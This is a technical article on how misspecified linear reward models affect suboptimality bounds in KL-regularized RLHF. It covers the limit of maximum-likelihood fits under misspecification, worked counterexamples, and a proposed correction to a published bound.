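# Misspecified linear rewards in KL-regularized RLHF: how the suboptimality bounds change

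## What do the standard bounds assume, and which assumptions can fail?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty that keeps it near the model it started from. Theorists study a simplified version of this procedure and bound how far the trained model falls short of the best one, given some number of comparisons. Nearly all of these bounds assume that the annotators' choices came from some reward function in the class that the learner searches. When no reward function in the class fits, the reward model is misspecified, and the bounds no longer apply as they stand.

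### The setting

A prompt x comes from some distribution. A policy π assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses y, so a language model is a policy. The starting model, usually the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, is the reference policy π_ref. For each comparison a prompt and two responses come from the comparison distribution, and an annotator picks one. The Bradley–Terry model supposes a true reward r* such that

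P(y beats y') = σ(r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

A linear reward has the form θ·φ(x,y), where φ lists d known features of the prompt and response and θ holds the unknown weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat φ as a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. They note that keeping φ fixed is a simplification, since real systems continue to train it during reward learning. Maximum likelihood, which here is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. These weights maximize the sum of log σ(θ·(φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l))) over the data, where y_w is the response chosen over y_l.

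Choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding any amount b(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves them unchanged. The data can therefore identify a reward only up to a shift per prompt. If a feature takes the same value on all responses to a prompt, as the prompt's own length does, no number of comparisons can determine its weight. This is harmless because the same shift cancels from the policy.

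To see why, take the objective that the policy maximizes:

J(π) = E[r*(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, averaged here over prompts. The KL strength β sets how heavily the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. For a given reward r, the maximizer is the Gibbs policy, proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Adding a shift b(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to x by the same factor, which cancels on normalization. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

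Write π* for the Gibbs policy of the true reward. The suboptimality gap of a policy π is J(π*) − J(π), and it has an exact form:

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The proof takes a line. Solving the Gibbs formula for the reward gives r* = β·log(π*/π_ref) plus a term in x alone, and substituting this into J leaves only the divergence. The identity is a special case of a lemma by Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, who analysed the KL-regularized objective at a time when most theory still maximized reward alone. (Notation is a trap here. Most later papers write η for 1/β, while Xiong and colleagues write η for β itself and use β for the width of a confidence bound.)

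Some papers instead measure the shortfall in reward alone, against the policy π_opt that maximizes r* without the KL penalty. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* that this benchmark adds at most β·KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) to the gap.

### The bounds when the model is right

Suppose that r* is exactly linear, with weights θ*. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights θ̂ from n comparisons satisfy

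‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

up to a small regularization term. The left side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward differences over the pairs in the dataset; Σ is the average outer product of their feature differences. The curvature constant γ is the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that can occur. If those differences reach R, then γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), which is about 0.20 for R = 1 and 0.0066 for R = 5. When one response nearly always wins, a change in its reward hardly moves the choice frequencies. Going from R = 1 to R = 5 raises the number of comparisons that the bound calls for by a factor of nearly 900.

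A policy can be poor even when the error on the compared pairs is small, because it may give high probability to responses unlike those in the data. The coverage factor accounts for this. In the linear case it is the length of Σ^(−1/2)·(E[φ(x,π*)] − v), where E[φ(x,π*)] is the average feature vector of the policy to be matched and v is a reference vector that the analyst can choose. If the compared responses hardly differ along some direction of feature space, Σ is small in that direction and the factor is large. The choice of v matters because of the shift. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). Comparing them gives no information about the first coordinate, so the factor can grow without limit when v = 0 but is at most 1 when v = (1,0).

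Multiplying the two gives a bound on the policy's suboptimality of order √(d/n) times the coverage factor. Zhu and colleagues proved it for a pessimistic method, which values each policy at the lowest figure consistent with the data, and they measured the gap in unregularized reward. A lower bound of the same order shows that no method can do better in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues also showed that the bound can fail without pessimism. They constructed a problem with four responses in which the policy that takes the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expectation, however many comparisons it has. Xiong and colleagues extended the √(d/n) rate to the KL-regularized gap, again with pessimism and a coverage factor.

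That rate turned out to be too cautious for the regularized objective. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, pointed out that the earlier proofs bound the gap by the reward error to the first power, and throw away a negative KL term on the way. Keeping the curvature of the objective gives

gap ≤ (1/β)·E[Var(r̂ − r*)],

where r̂ is the fitted reward and the variance runs over responses from the Gibbs policy of some reward between r̂ and r*. The mean squared error of the reward falls like 1/n, so the gap now does too. The variance also ignores any shift per prompt, as it should.

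The remaining step was to control that in-between policy, and the later papers differ mainly in how they do so. In the 2024 paper, the learner collects comparisons in two batches, the first from π_ref and the second from the Gibbs policy fitted to the first. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use a fixed dataset and a pessimistic reward estimate. Because this estimate is below the true reward everywhere, they can replace the in-between policy with π*, and only π* needs coverage. They also proved that the required sample size must include a multiplicative factor for the coverage of π*. Their main theorem is for observed numerical rewards, with an extension to Bradley–Terry comparisons. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* by Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025),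 the learner observes rewards as it goes, uses optimistic estimates, and needs no coverage in advance.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops both pessimism and optimism and uses the Gibbs policy of a reward fitted by maximum likelihood. With rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate Gibbs policy stays within a factor e^(1/β) of π_ref, so data that cover π_ref cover all of them to some degree. The bound then includes a constant of order e^(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.1. This growth at small β is consistent with the four-response counterexample, since a policy that always takes the top-scoring response is the limit of the Gibbs policy as β goes to zero.

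The most complete answer so far is for a simpler problem, with finitely many prompts and responses and observed rewards. For this problem, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors for every value of β. The table shows the fast rates in terms of β, without constants and logarithmic factors.

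| Source | Data and method | Gap after n samples | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Comparisons in two batches | e^B·log N / (βn) | All responses, by π_ref |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed dataset, pessimistic reward | D²·log N / (βn) | Optimal policy |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Rewards gathered online, optimistic | d_E·log N / (βn) | None in advance |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed comparisons, plain maximum likelihood | e^(2/β)·C·log N / (βn) | Reference policy |
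| Ji and colleagues, 2026 | Fixed dataset of rewards, finite problem | K/(βn) if β ≥ √(K/n); otherwise √(K/n) | Optimal policy |

Here log N measures the size of the reward class and is about d for linear rewards. B is the largest possible reward, D² and C are coverage factors, and d_E is another measure of the class's complexity. K is the number of prompts times the number of responses times a coverage factor. The bound in the first row also requires an initial batch of order e^B·log N/β², times its own coverage factor. The last row shows where the fast rate stops, which is at β = 0.1 when K = 100 and n = 10,000. With those values, the gap is of order 0.01 at β = 1 and of order 0.1 for any β below 0.1.

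Several of these papers allow reward classes much richer than the linear one, but each theorem still requires the true reward to belong to the class.

### Three ways for the model to be wrong

The true reward may not be linear in φ. If the only feature is word count and readers like answers of middling length, no weight on word count can express their taste. Nika and colleagues measure this kind of failure by the largest error of a good linear approximation over all prompts and responses. Since neither the data nor the Gibbs policy depends on shifts, it makes sense to allow one. The uniform misspecification is then

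ε = min over θ and b of max over x and y of |r*(x,y) − θ·φ(x,y) − b(x)|.

The weights that attain ε, denoted θ°, give the best uniform approximation. The average misspecification ε₂ is the smallest root-mean-square error, rather than the smallest maximum error, over all choices of weights and shift, with prompts drawn from their usual distribution and responses from π_ref. It never exceeds ε.

ε and ε₂ can differ greatly. Suppose there is one prompt, and all its responses have the same features. One response has reward 1 and probability 0.0001 under π_ref; the others have reward 0. A constant shift of one half minimizes the worst-case error, so ε = 0.5, while ε₂ is only 0.01. Yet at β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives the rare response a probability of 69%. A learner with these features cannot distinguish the responses, so it stays at π_ref, and its suboptimality gap is about 0.12, roughly twelve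 times ε₂. An error that is negligible on average under the reference policy can therefore be large on a response that the optimal policy favors. Maximum likelihood is not designed to minimize either error. With unlimited comparisons it converges to a parameter θ†, which in general differs from θ°.

The link from reward to choice may not be logistic, even if the reward is linear. An annotator who clicks at random on one pair in ten never favours a response with probability above 95%, however much better it is. The Bradley–Terry model also makes odds multiply, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C 90% of the time. A true rate of 80% would contradict the model without changing the ranking of the three. When the link is not logistic, the fitted reward can be wrong even if ε and ε₂ are both zero, because they measure only differences between rewards, not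 how people turn a reward into a choice.

Finally, there may be no common reward. If half the annotators always prefer the terse answer and half always prefer the detailed one, the pooled data show a tie, although nobody is indifferent. Preferences may also be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 60% of the time. No reward can reproduce this cycle, because it would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A. The 2025 analysis of fixed datasets by Zhao and colleagues explicitly excludes such preferences.

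This last failure is more fundamental than the other two, because the suboptimality gap is undefined without r*. Wu and colleagues handle this case with a general preference model, which requires only that the probabilities of y beating y' and of y' beating y sum to one. They replace the best policy with the equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which each policy's payoff is its probability of winning the comparison minus a KL penalty for deviating from π_ref. The gap becomes the equilibrium value minus the learned policy's value against its worst-case opponent. They obtain a 1/n-type rate for this gap as well, but the bound again grows exponentially in 1/β, and it requires the true preference probabilities to belong to the class that the learner fits.

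## What does the fitted reward converge to when the linear model is wrong?

The standard bounds depend on the distance between the fitted weights θ̂ and the true weights θ*. If the true reward is not linear in the features, there is no θ*, but logistic regression still returns some θ̂. As the number of comparisons grows, θ̂ converges to a limiting parameter θ†, which depends on both the annotators' preferences and which pairs of responses they saw.

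### The score equation

Write z = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y') for the feature difference of a pair, and p* for the true probability that y beats y'. A linear reward with weights θ predicts σ(θ·z) instead. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood of the comparisons approaches

ℓ(θ) = E[p*·log σ(θ·z) + (1 − p*)·log(1 − σ(θ·z))],

where the expectation runs over the comparison distribution. This function is concave, so its maximum is where the gradient vanishes. The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u) and that of log(1 − σ(u)) is −σ(u), so the condition simplifies to

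E[(p* − σ(θ†·z))·z] = 0.

This is the score equation, which sets the gradient of the log-likelihood (the score) to zero. For each feature, the prediction errors, weighted by the difference in that feature between the two answers, must average to zero, though individual errors need not be zero. Equivalently, the winner's average lead over the loser in each feature is the same in the fitted model as in the data. If winning answers are on average 20 words longer than losing ones, a model whose reward includes word count as a feature will predict the same average gap, whether or not readers' taste for length is linear.

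When the model is right, p* = σ(θ*·z) on every pair, so every term is zero at θ*. The comparison distribution then does not affect the limit, as long as the feature differences span all directions. When the model is wrong, errors on some pairs have to offset errors on others, so the limit depends on how often each pair appears.

The limit θ† also minimizes the average KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities, because ℓ(θ) equals −E[KL(p* ‖ σ(θ·z))] up to a term that does not contain θ. The fit is therefore a projection of the true preferences onto the linear rewards, with each pair weighted by its frequency. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves this for finitely many prompts and responses, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. The divergence here compares the distributions of two biased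 coins for each pair. It is unrelated to the KL penalty in J and does not involve β.

The general result is much older than RLHF. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) gave a unified account of what the maximum likelihood estimator converges to when the model family does not contain the true distribution. The estimator still has a well-defined limit, which White interpreted in information-theoretic terms, crediting earlier work by Berk and Huber. White also showed that the standard significance tests become invalid and gave robust replacements.

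*Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) shows that a limit exists only if there is no nonzero weight vector under which the winner never scores below the loser. A Bradley–Terry annotator gives every response some chance of winning, so this condition holds whenever the feature differences span all directions. But if annotators always choose the longer answer, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on length grows, and θ̂ diverges. Theorists usually prevent this by restricting the weights to a bounded set. If the restriction binds, the score equation no longer holds, but the fit is still the KL projection onto the rewards that the set allows.

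### How the estimate behaves around its limit

Expanding the score around θ† shows that √n·(θ̂ − θ†) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹, which statisticians call the sandwich covariance. Here

H = E[σ'(θ†·z)·zzᵀ] and G = E[(o − σ(θ†·z))²·zzᵀ],

where o is 1 if y wins and 0 otherwise. H is the curvature of the likelihood and G is the covariance of the score. They coincide when the model is right, and the sandwich collapses to the textbook H⁻¹. Otherwise they differ by

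G − H = E[(p* − σ(θ†·z))·(1 − 2σ(θ†·z))·zzᵀ],

which can be positive or negative, so textbook standard errors may be too small or too large.

Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, summarize the effect with the effective dimension d_eff = trace(H⁻¹G), which equals d when the model is correct. The expected excess log-loss of θ̂ over θ† is about d_eff/(2n). For logistic regression, d_eff is at most d/γ, because no squared prediction error exceeds 1 and the slope of σ never falls below γ. So for large n, the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward differences, measured from θ† rather than from the truth, is at most of order √(d/(γ²n)). This is the rate that Zhu and colleagues proved for the correct model, with θ† in place of θ*.

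Chardon and colleagues compare the correct and misspecified cases at finite n. Let M be the larger of e and the length of θ†, with the features scaled so that E[zzᵀ] is the identity. For feature differences that are Gaussian or close enough to Gaussian, they prove that with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) the estimate exists and its excess log-loss is at most of order (d + M·t)/n, up to a factor log⁴M, once n exceeds M·(d + M·t) by a similar factor. Under a correct model, t replaces M·t in both places. They also show that the extra M is unavoidable in general. Since it does not multiply d, it makes little difference unless the weights are large or the required confidence is extreme. The restriction on the features matters because for some light-tailed distributions the dependence on M is exponential, even under a correct model.

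Misspecification therefore does little harm to the rate of convergence, but it makes the estimate converge to the wrong reward, which more data cannot correct. The bound of Zhu and colleagues for nonlinear rewards also contains a term that does not shrink with n. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, removed that term with a sharper analysis. They assume that the true reward belongs to the class, so the term came from the earlier proof and not from misspecification. A sharper analysis cannot remove the distance from r* to the limiting reward, because that distance is a property of the problem.

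### Three responses and one feature

An example adapted from Gopalan and colleagues shows how bad the limit can be. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the same arithmetic applies here. One prompt has three responses with true rewards (1, 2, 0). Their values on the only feature are (1, −1, 0), so a linear reward assigns them (θ, −θ, 0). Response 2 is the best and response 1 is second, but no θ can place both above response 3.

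Before any shift, the errors of the linear reward are 1 − θ, 2 + θ and 0. The best shift is halfway between the largest and smallest errors, which leaves a maximum error of half their range. The range is smallest when 1 − θ = 2 + θ, so the best uniform approximation has θ° = −0.5. Its errors before the shift are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which gives ε = 0.75.

Maximum likelihood works from pairs:

| Pair | True reward difference | Fitted difference | θ that fits this pair exactly |
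|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus 2 | −1 | 2θ | −0.5 |
| 1 minus 3 | 1 | θ | +1 |
| 2 minus 3 | 2 | −θ | −2 |

If the linear model were correct, the three entries in the last column would be equal. Here they differ, so θ† is a compromise between them, and changing the frequencies of the pairs can move it anywhere between −2 and +1.

Suppose the three pairs are equally frequent. The true win probabilities are σ(−1) = 0.269, σ(1) = 0.731 and σ(2) = 0.881, so the score equation is

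2·(0.269 − σ(2θ)) + (0.731 − σ(θ)) − (0.881 − σ(−θ)) = 0.

Since σ(−θ) = 1 − σ(θ), this reduces to σ(2θ) + σ(θ) = 0.694. The solution is θ† ≈ −0.43, where the two terms are 0.299 and 0.395. The fitted rewards are about (−0.43, 0.43, 0). This correctly ranks response 2 first but puts response 1 below response 3.

Now let a share w of the comparisons be between responses 1 and 3, and split the rest equally between the other two pairs. Because the log-likelihood is concave, θ† has the same sign as the score at θ = 0, which is 0.231·w − 0.421·(1 − w). This is positive once w exceeds about 65%. At w = 90% the limit is +0.60, at 99% it is +0.95, and it tends to +1 as the other pairs disappear from the data. The fitted rewards are then close to (1, −1, 0). The fitted reward prefers response 1 to response 2, and in fact ranks the best response last. (What a policy trained on such a reward does depends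 on β, a matter for the discussion of the KL penalty.)

These annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly and supply unlimited comparisons, so the choice of pairs alone flips the sign of the fitted weight. The usual statistics would not reveal the problem. With 10,000 comparisons at w = 99%, the sandwich standard error of θ̂ is about 0.02, so a confidence interval around +0.95 excludes every negative weight.

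The frequencies in the version of Gopalan and colleagues are somewhat contrived, since the reference policy there is uniform and independent draws from it would make the three pairs equally frequent. But a lopsided reference policy can produce the wrong sign with independent draws. Suppose that both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from π_ref, that pairs of identical responses are discarded, and that π_ref produces responses 1 and 3 equally often. A short calculation then gives the wrong sign whenever π_ref produces response 2 less than about 12% of the time. It is not unusual in RLHF for the starting model to produce a good response this rarely.

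θ† depends on the frequencies, so an analyst can change it by reweighting the comparisons. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) do this in *Chatbot Arena* for a public leaderboard where users vote between answers from two anonymous language models. Their sampling favours closely matched models, but they define the Bradley–Terry scores as the minimizers of the log-loss under a uniform distribution over pairs. They therefore weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability, and they report sandwich intervals because the model may be wrong. For the three responses at w = 99%, the same weighting would move the limit from +0.95 back to −0.43. The standard error at 10,000 comparisons would rise to about 0.11, because only about 100 of them would involve response 2.

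*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines another target, an equally weighted least-squares projection of the log-odds of each pair onto Bradley–Terry scores. The one-feature analogue of this target is θ = −0.5, regardless of how often each pair appears. Both approaches remove the accidental dependence on the sampling scheme, but the linear reward is still wrong because it ranks response 1 below response 3. They are also better suited to a leaderboard of a few dozen models than to a reward model, because nobody can collect data on every pair of possible responses to a prompt.

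### A guarantee on average

The limit is not arbitrary, however. On the comparison distribution itself, maximum likelihood does nearly as well as any linear reward could. Let Δ* = r*(x,y) − r*(x,y') be the true reward difference, and measure a weight vector by its mean squared error on such differences,

D(θ) = E[(θ·z − Δ*)²].

If θ_LS is the weight vector that minimizes D, then

D(θ†) ≤ D(θ_LS)/(4γ).

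The proof compares KL divergence with squared error. Fix a and consider KL(σ(a) ‖ σ(b)) as a function of b. At b = a it is zero, and so is its derivative, σ(b) − σ(a). Its second derivative is the slope σ'(b), which is never more than 1/4 and, over the differences that can occur, never less than γ. Integrating twice gives

(γ/2)·(a − b)² ≤ KL(σ(a) ‖ σ(b)) ≤ (1/8)·(a − b)².

Set a = Δ* and b = θ·z, and average over pairs. Write K(θ) for the resulting average divergence. Then

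(γ/2)·D(θ†) ≤ K(θ†) ≤ K(θ_LS) ≤ (1/8)·D(θ_LS).

The middle inequality holds because θ† minimizes K. Dividing by γ/2 finishes the proof. If the learner restricts the weights to a bounded set, the same argument works with both minima taken over that set. The constant γ has to cover the fitted differences as well as the true ones.

Wu and colleagues also use the smallest slope of σ to pass from choices to rewards, but under a correct model and by way of squared errors in win probability. That route costs a factor of 1/γ² rather than 1/γ. (Their lemma prints the factor to the first power, a slip that affects the constant and not the rate.)

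The factor 1/(4γ) is about 1.3 when reward differences stay below 1, and about 38 when they reach 5. It can be much larger than necessary. In the three-response example with equal frequencies, θ_LS equals θ° = −0.5, and D is 1.50 there and 1.51 at θ†, although the inequality allows a factor of 2.4.

If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from π_ref, the mean squared error on reward differences is twice the variance of the reward error. The limiting reward then has a root-mean-square error of at most ε₂/(2√γ) after the best shift for each prompt, where ε₂ is the average misspecification. The proof uses Δ* only as the log-odds of the true win probability, not as a difference of rewards, so the guarantee also covers annotators whose preferences no reward describes, as long as no choice is certain.

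### No guarantee in the worst case

The average error over the comparison distribution can be small even when the error on a rare pair is large. At w = 99% in the example, the root-mean-square error of θ† is 0.30, close to the best possible for those frequencies. But the error on the difference between responses 1 and 2 is 2.9, which is enough to reverse their order.

No multiple of ε bounds the worst error either. Take responses A, B and C with true rewards 0, 0.2 and 0, and feature values 0, 0.01 and 1. The constant reward θ = 0 is within ε = 0.1 of the truth after a shift. If annotators compare only A with B, maximum likelihood sets 0.01·θ = 0.2, so θ† = 20. This fits the comparisons perfectly but gives C a reward of 20, although C is no better than A. Moving B's feature value closer to zero makes this error arbitrarily large without changing ε. Including a few comparisons with C would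 lower θ† by an amount that depends on their frequency.

Data on real comparisons fit this pattern of good average prediction and fragile rankings. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, Go, tennis and Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. For most datasets, they fitted ratings on one part of the data and added them as extra features in a logistic regression on the rest. If the model were right, these features would not improve the fit beyond chance. For Chatbot Arena, the p-value was 0.001 on roughly 1.5 million votes, which is evidence of a detectable misfit rather than a large one. Every player or language model had its own rating in these tests, so the misfit must come from the logistic link, the absence of a common scale of strength, or changes over time, rather than from poorly chosen features.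 Tang and colleagues also observed changes over time in the game data.

Elo ratings, which take gradient steps on the same log-likelihood, nevertheless predicted outcomes at least as well as more flexible models on most of the datasets. Tang and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, where the extra estimation error of a more flexible model outweighs its better fit. They also warn that when the matchmaking is arbitrary, Elo can fail to recover a consistent order of the players even if one exists.

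## What extra term does misspecification add to the suboptimality bound?

With unlimited comparisons, maximum likelihood returns the linear reward with weights θ†. A policy trained on this reward can lose value because no linear reward matches r*, and because θ† can be worse than the best uniform approximation θ°. We start with the loss from using θ°, since this is a fixed reward of known accuracy and requires no estimation from data.

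### A fixed reward that is wrong by at most ε

Let r̃ be any reward that is within ε of r* on every prompt and response, after a shift per prompt. Let π̃ be its Gibbs policy, and write J̃ for the objective J with r̃ in place of r*. The shift changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so take it to be zero. Then

J(π*) ≤ J̃(π*) + ε ≤ J̃(π̃) + ε ≤ J(π̃) + 2ε.

The outer steps swap one reward for the other, which changes a policy's expected reward by at most ε and doesn't affect its KL penalty. The middle step holds because π̃ maximizes J̃. The suboptimality gap is therefore at most 2ε for every β. The factor of 2 appears because the expected reward under r̃ may be too low by ε for the best policy and too high by ε for π̃.

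This argument makes no use of the penalty. When β is large, a small error in the reward hardly moves the Gibbs policy, and π* is a maximum of J, so a small move away from it costs little. An exact formula captures this. Let e = r̃ − r* be the error, and let π_t be the Gibbs policy of r* + t·e, so that π_t goes from π* to π̃ as t goes from 0 to 1. Define

F(t) = β·E[log E_ref exp((r* + t·e)/β)],

where the inner expectation is over responses from π_ref and the outer one over prompts. The first derivative F'(t) is the average of e under π_t. The second derivative is Var_t(e)/β, where Var_t is the variance under π_t for a given prompt, averaged over prompts. The gap equals β·KL(π̃ ‖ π*), and inserting the two Gibbs formulas turns this into F'(1) − F(1) + F(0). Integration by parts then gives

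gap = (1/β)·∫₀¹ t·Var_t(e) dt.

A quantity that stays between −ε and ε has variance at most ε², and the integral of t from 0 to 1 is one half, so the gap is also at most ε²/(2β).

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, follow the same path for an optimistic estimate, which is nowhere below r*. In that case the average of e² under π_t can only grow with t, so its value under π̃ is enough, and the gap is at most E[e²]/(2β) with responses from π̃. (Their proof weights the path by 1 − t where it should have t, a slip that does not affect the result.)

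The bounds 2ε and ε²/(2β) cross at ε = 4β. For ε = 0.1, an error that can shift a 50–50 preference to 55–45, they compare as follows.

| β | 2ε | ε²/(2β) | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.047 |
| 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The last column comes from a short calculation. Since π* is proportional to π̃·exp(−e/β), the gap on one prompt equals

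E[e] + β·log E[exp(−e/β)],

with both averages under π̃. The exponential is convex, so for a given mean of e this is largest when e takes only the values ε and −ε. Maximizing over their probabilities gives β·(m − 1 − log m), where m = s/(1 − e^(−s)) and s = 2ε/β. This approaches ε²/(2β) when ε is small compared with β, and 2ε when it is large, so neither constant can be improved.

Both bounds assume that the errors occur where they do the most harm. In the earlier example of a rare good response, with ε = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the bounds are 1 and 1.25, but the actual gap is about 0.12.

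### The published bound for a fitted reward

In practice the learner has to fit the reward, and Nika and colleagues proposed a bound for this case in their Theorem 6.1. They assume finitely many prompts and responses, rewards between 0 and 1, and annotators who follow a Bradley–Terry model with reward r*. The learner fits a linear reward by maximum likelihood, then solves the KL-regularized problem exactly within a class of loglinear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in policy features up to normalization. They also assume this class contains the optimal regularized policy.

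Their measure of misspecification, ε_app, is the largest error of some linear reward in their class. It does not allow a separate shift for each prompt, so it is never smaller than ε and can be twice as large, as in the three-response example of the previous section.

The theorem states that, with high probability,

G(π̂) ≤ D(π̂) + Õ(Λ·√(d/n)) + 2ε_app,

where π̂ is the learned policy and Õ hides logarithmic factors and γ. Here G is the shortfall in reward alone, against π_opt. D is the difference between G and the suboptimality gap, so subtracting D from both sides leaves a bound on the gap itself. The coverage factor Λ is one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ plus a small regularization term.

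This is the realizable bound plus 2ε_app. As n grows, the coverage term vanishes, leaving the same floor as a fixed reward with error ε_app. Nika and colleagues describe this floor as a constant that more data cannot improve. If the theorem were right, then with enough data, fitting the reward to comparisons would add no error beyond that of the best linear reward.

### Where the proof goes wrong

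Nika and colleagues prove this in a few lines in their Appendix G. The first line bounds the gap by the difference between the average of r* − r̂ under π* and its average under π̂, where r̂ is the fitted reward. This is the three-step comparison again, with r̂ in place of r̃. It doesn't require r* to be linear, but it does require the policy class to contain the Gibbs policy of r̂, which holds if the class contains π_ref and the policy features can express the reward features. The proof writes an equality where dropping the middle term gives an inequality, and it omits a sampling error of order √(log(1/δ)/n) from optimizing on a finite set of prompts, but neither affects the floor.

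The next line splits the error. Write r° for their best linear reward, so that

r* − r̂ = (r* − r°) + (r° − r̂).

The difference r* − r° is at most ε_app everywhere, so it contributes at most 2ε_app to the gap. This step is also sound, although it uses Hölder's inequality rather than the cited Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

For r° − r̂, the paper cites its theorem for the realizable case, whose proof has two steps. The first uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the contribution of r° − r̂ by a coverage factor times ‖θ̂ − θ°‖_Σ. This still works under misspecification because both rewards are linear. The second uses Lemma 3.1 of Zhu et al. to show that the distance between the fitted and true weights shrinks like √(d/n). That lemma assumes that the true weights generated the data, but here the data came from r*, which is not linear, so the assumption fails.

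Under misspecification, the lemma's proof fails at the step that bounds the gradient of the log-loss. Because the log-loss is curved, the distance from θ̂ to the true weights θ* is at most of order 1/γ times the size of the gradient at θ*. That gradient is the average of the prediction errors weighted by feature differences, as in the score equation. When the choices follow σ(θ*·z), it has mean zero and its size shrinks like √(d/n). The gradient at θ° instead approaches a fixed vector, which is nonzero unless θ° = θ†.

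A theorem can survive a faulty proof, but this one does not. The counterexample is a variant of the previous section's example with responses A, B and C:

| Response | True reward | Feature | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Annotators again compare only A with B, so θ† = 1 fits their preferences exactly. The true and fitted rewards all lie between 0 and 1. A weight of 1/11 gives rewards within 0.091 of the true ones on all three responses, so 2ε_app is about 0.18. The average squared feature difference is 0.01, so Λ is about 10 and the sampling term vanishes as n grows. Each response has its own policy feature, so every policy with full support is loglinear and the remaining assumptions hold.

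Now let β = 0.1, and let π_ref produce C once in 1,000 times and A and B equally often otherwise. With unlimited comparisons, the learned policy produces C 92% of the time, whereas π* produces it about 0.05% of the time. The suboptimality gap is 0.67, more than three times the floor that the theorem allows. Nearly all of the gap comes from the KL penalty of 0.61 that the learned policy incurs by moving to a response that is no better than A.

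### The missing term

The argument can be repaired by bounding the distance between θ† and θ°. The bound below is an original calculation, not a published theorem.

The best uniform approximation misjudges the reward of each response by at most ε after the shift, so it misjudges a reward difference by at most 2ε. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the predicted win probability σ(θ°·z) is within ε/2 of the true probability p*. At θ† the score equation holds, so E[(p* − σ(θ†·z))·z] = 0. Adding and subtracting σ(θ°·z) gives

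E[(σ(θ†·z) − σ(θ°·z))·z] = E[(p* − σ(θ°·z))·z].

Take the inner product of both sides with v = θ† − θ°. On the left, the difference in σ has the same sign as v·z and is at least γ times as large, so the left side is at least γ·E[(v·z)²]. The right side is at most (ε/2)·E|v·z|, which is at most (ε/2)·√E[(v·z)²]. With Σ = E[zzᵀ], the root-mean-square of v·z is ‖v‖_Σ, and dividing through gives

‖θ† − θ°‖_Σ ≤ ε/(2γ).

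If the learner restricts the weights to a bounded convex set that contains θ°, the score equation becomes an inequality in the direction the proof requires, so the result is unchanged. The constant γ only has to cover the predicted differences on the pairs that annotators compare.

The same idea repairs the lemma of Zhu and colleagues at finite n. The prediction errors at θ° consist of noise with mean zero, which the original proof handles, and a systematic part of at most ε/2. Carrying the systematic part through gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

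‖θ̂ − θ°‖_Σ ≤ ε/(2γ) + C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)),

up to the usual regularization term. Here Σ is the average over the pairs in the dataset.

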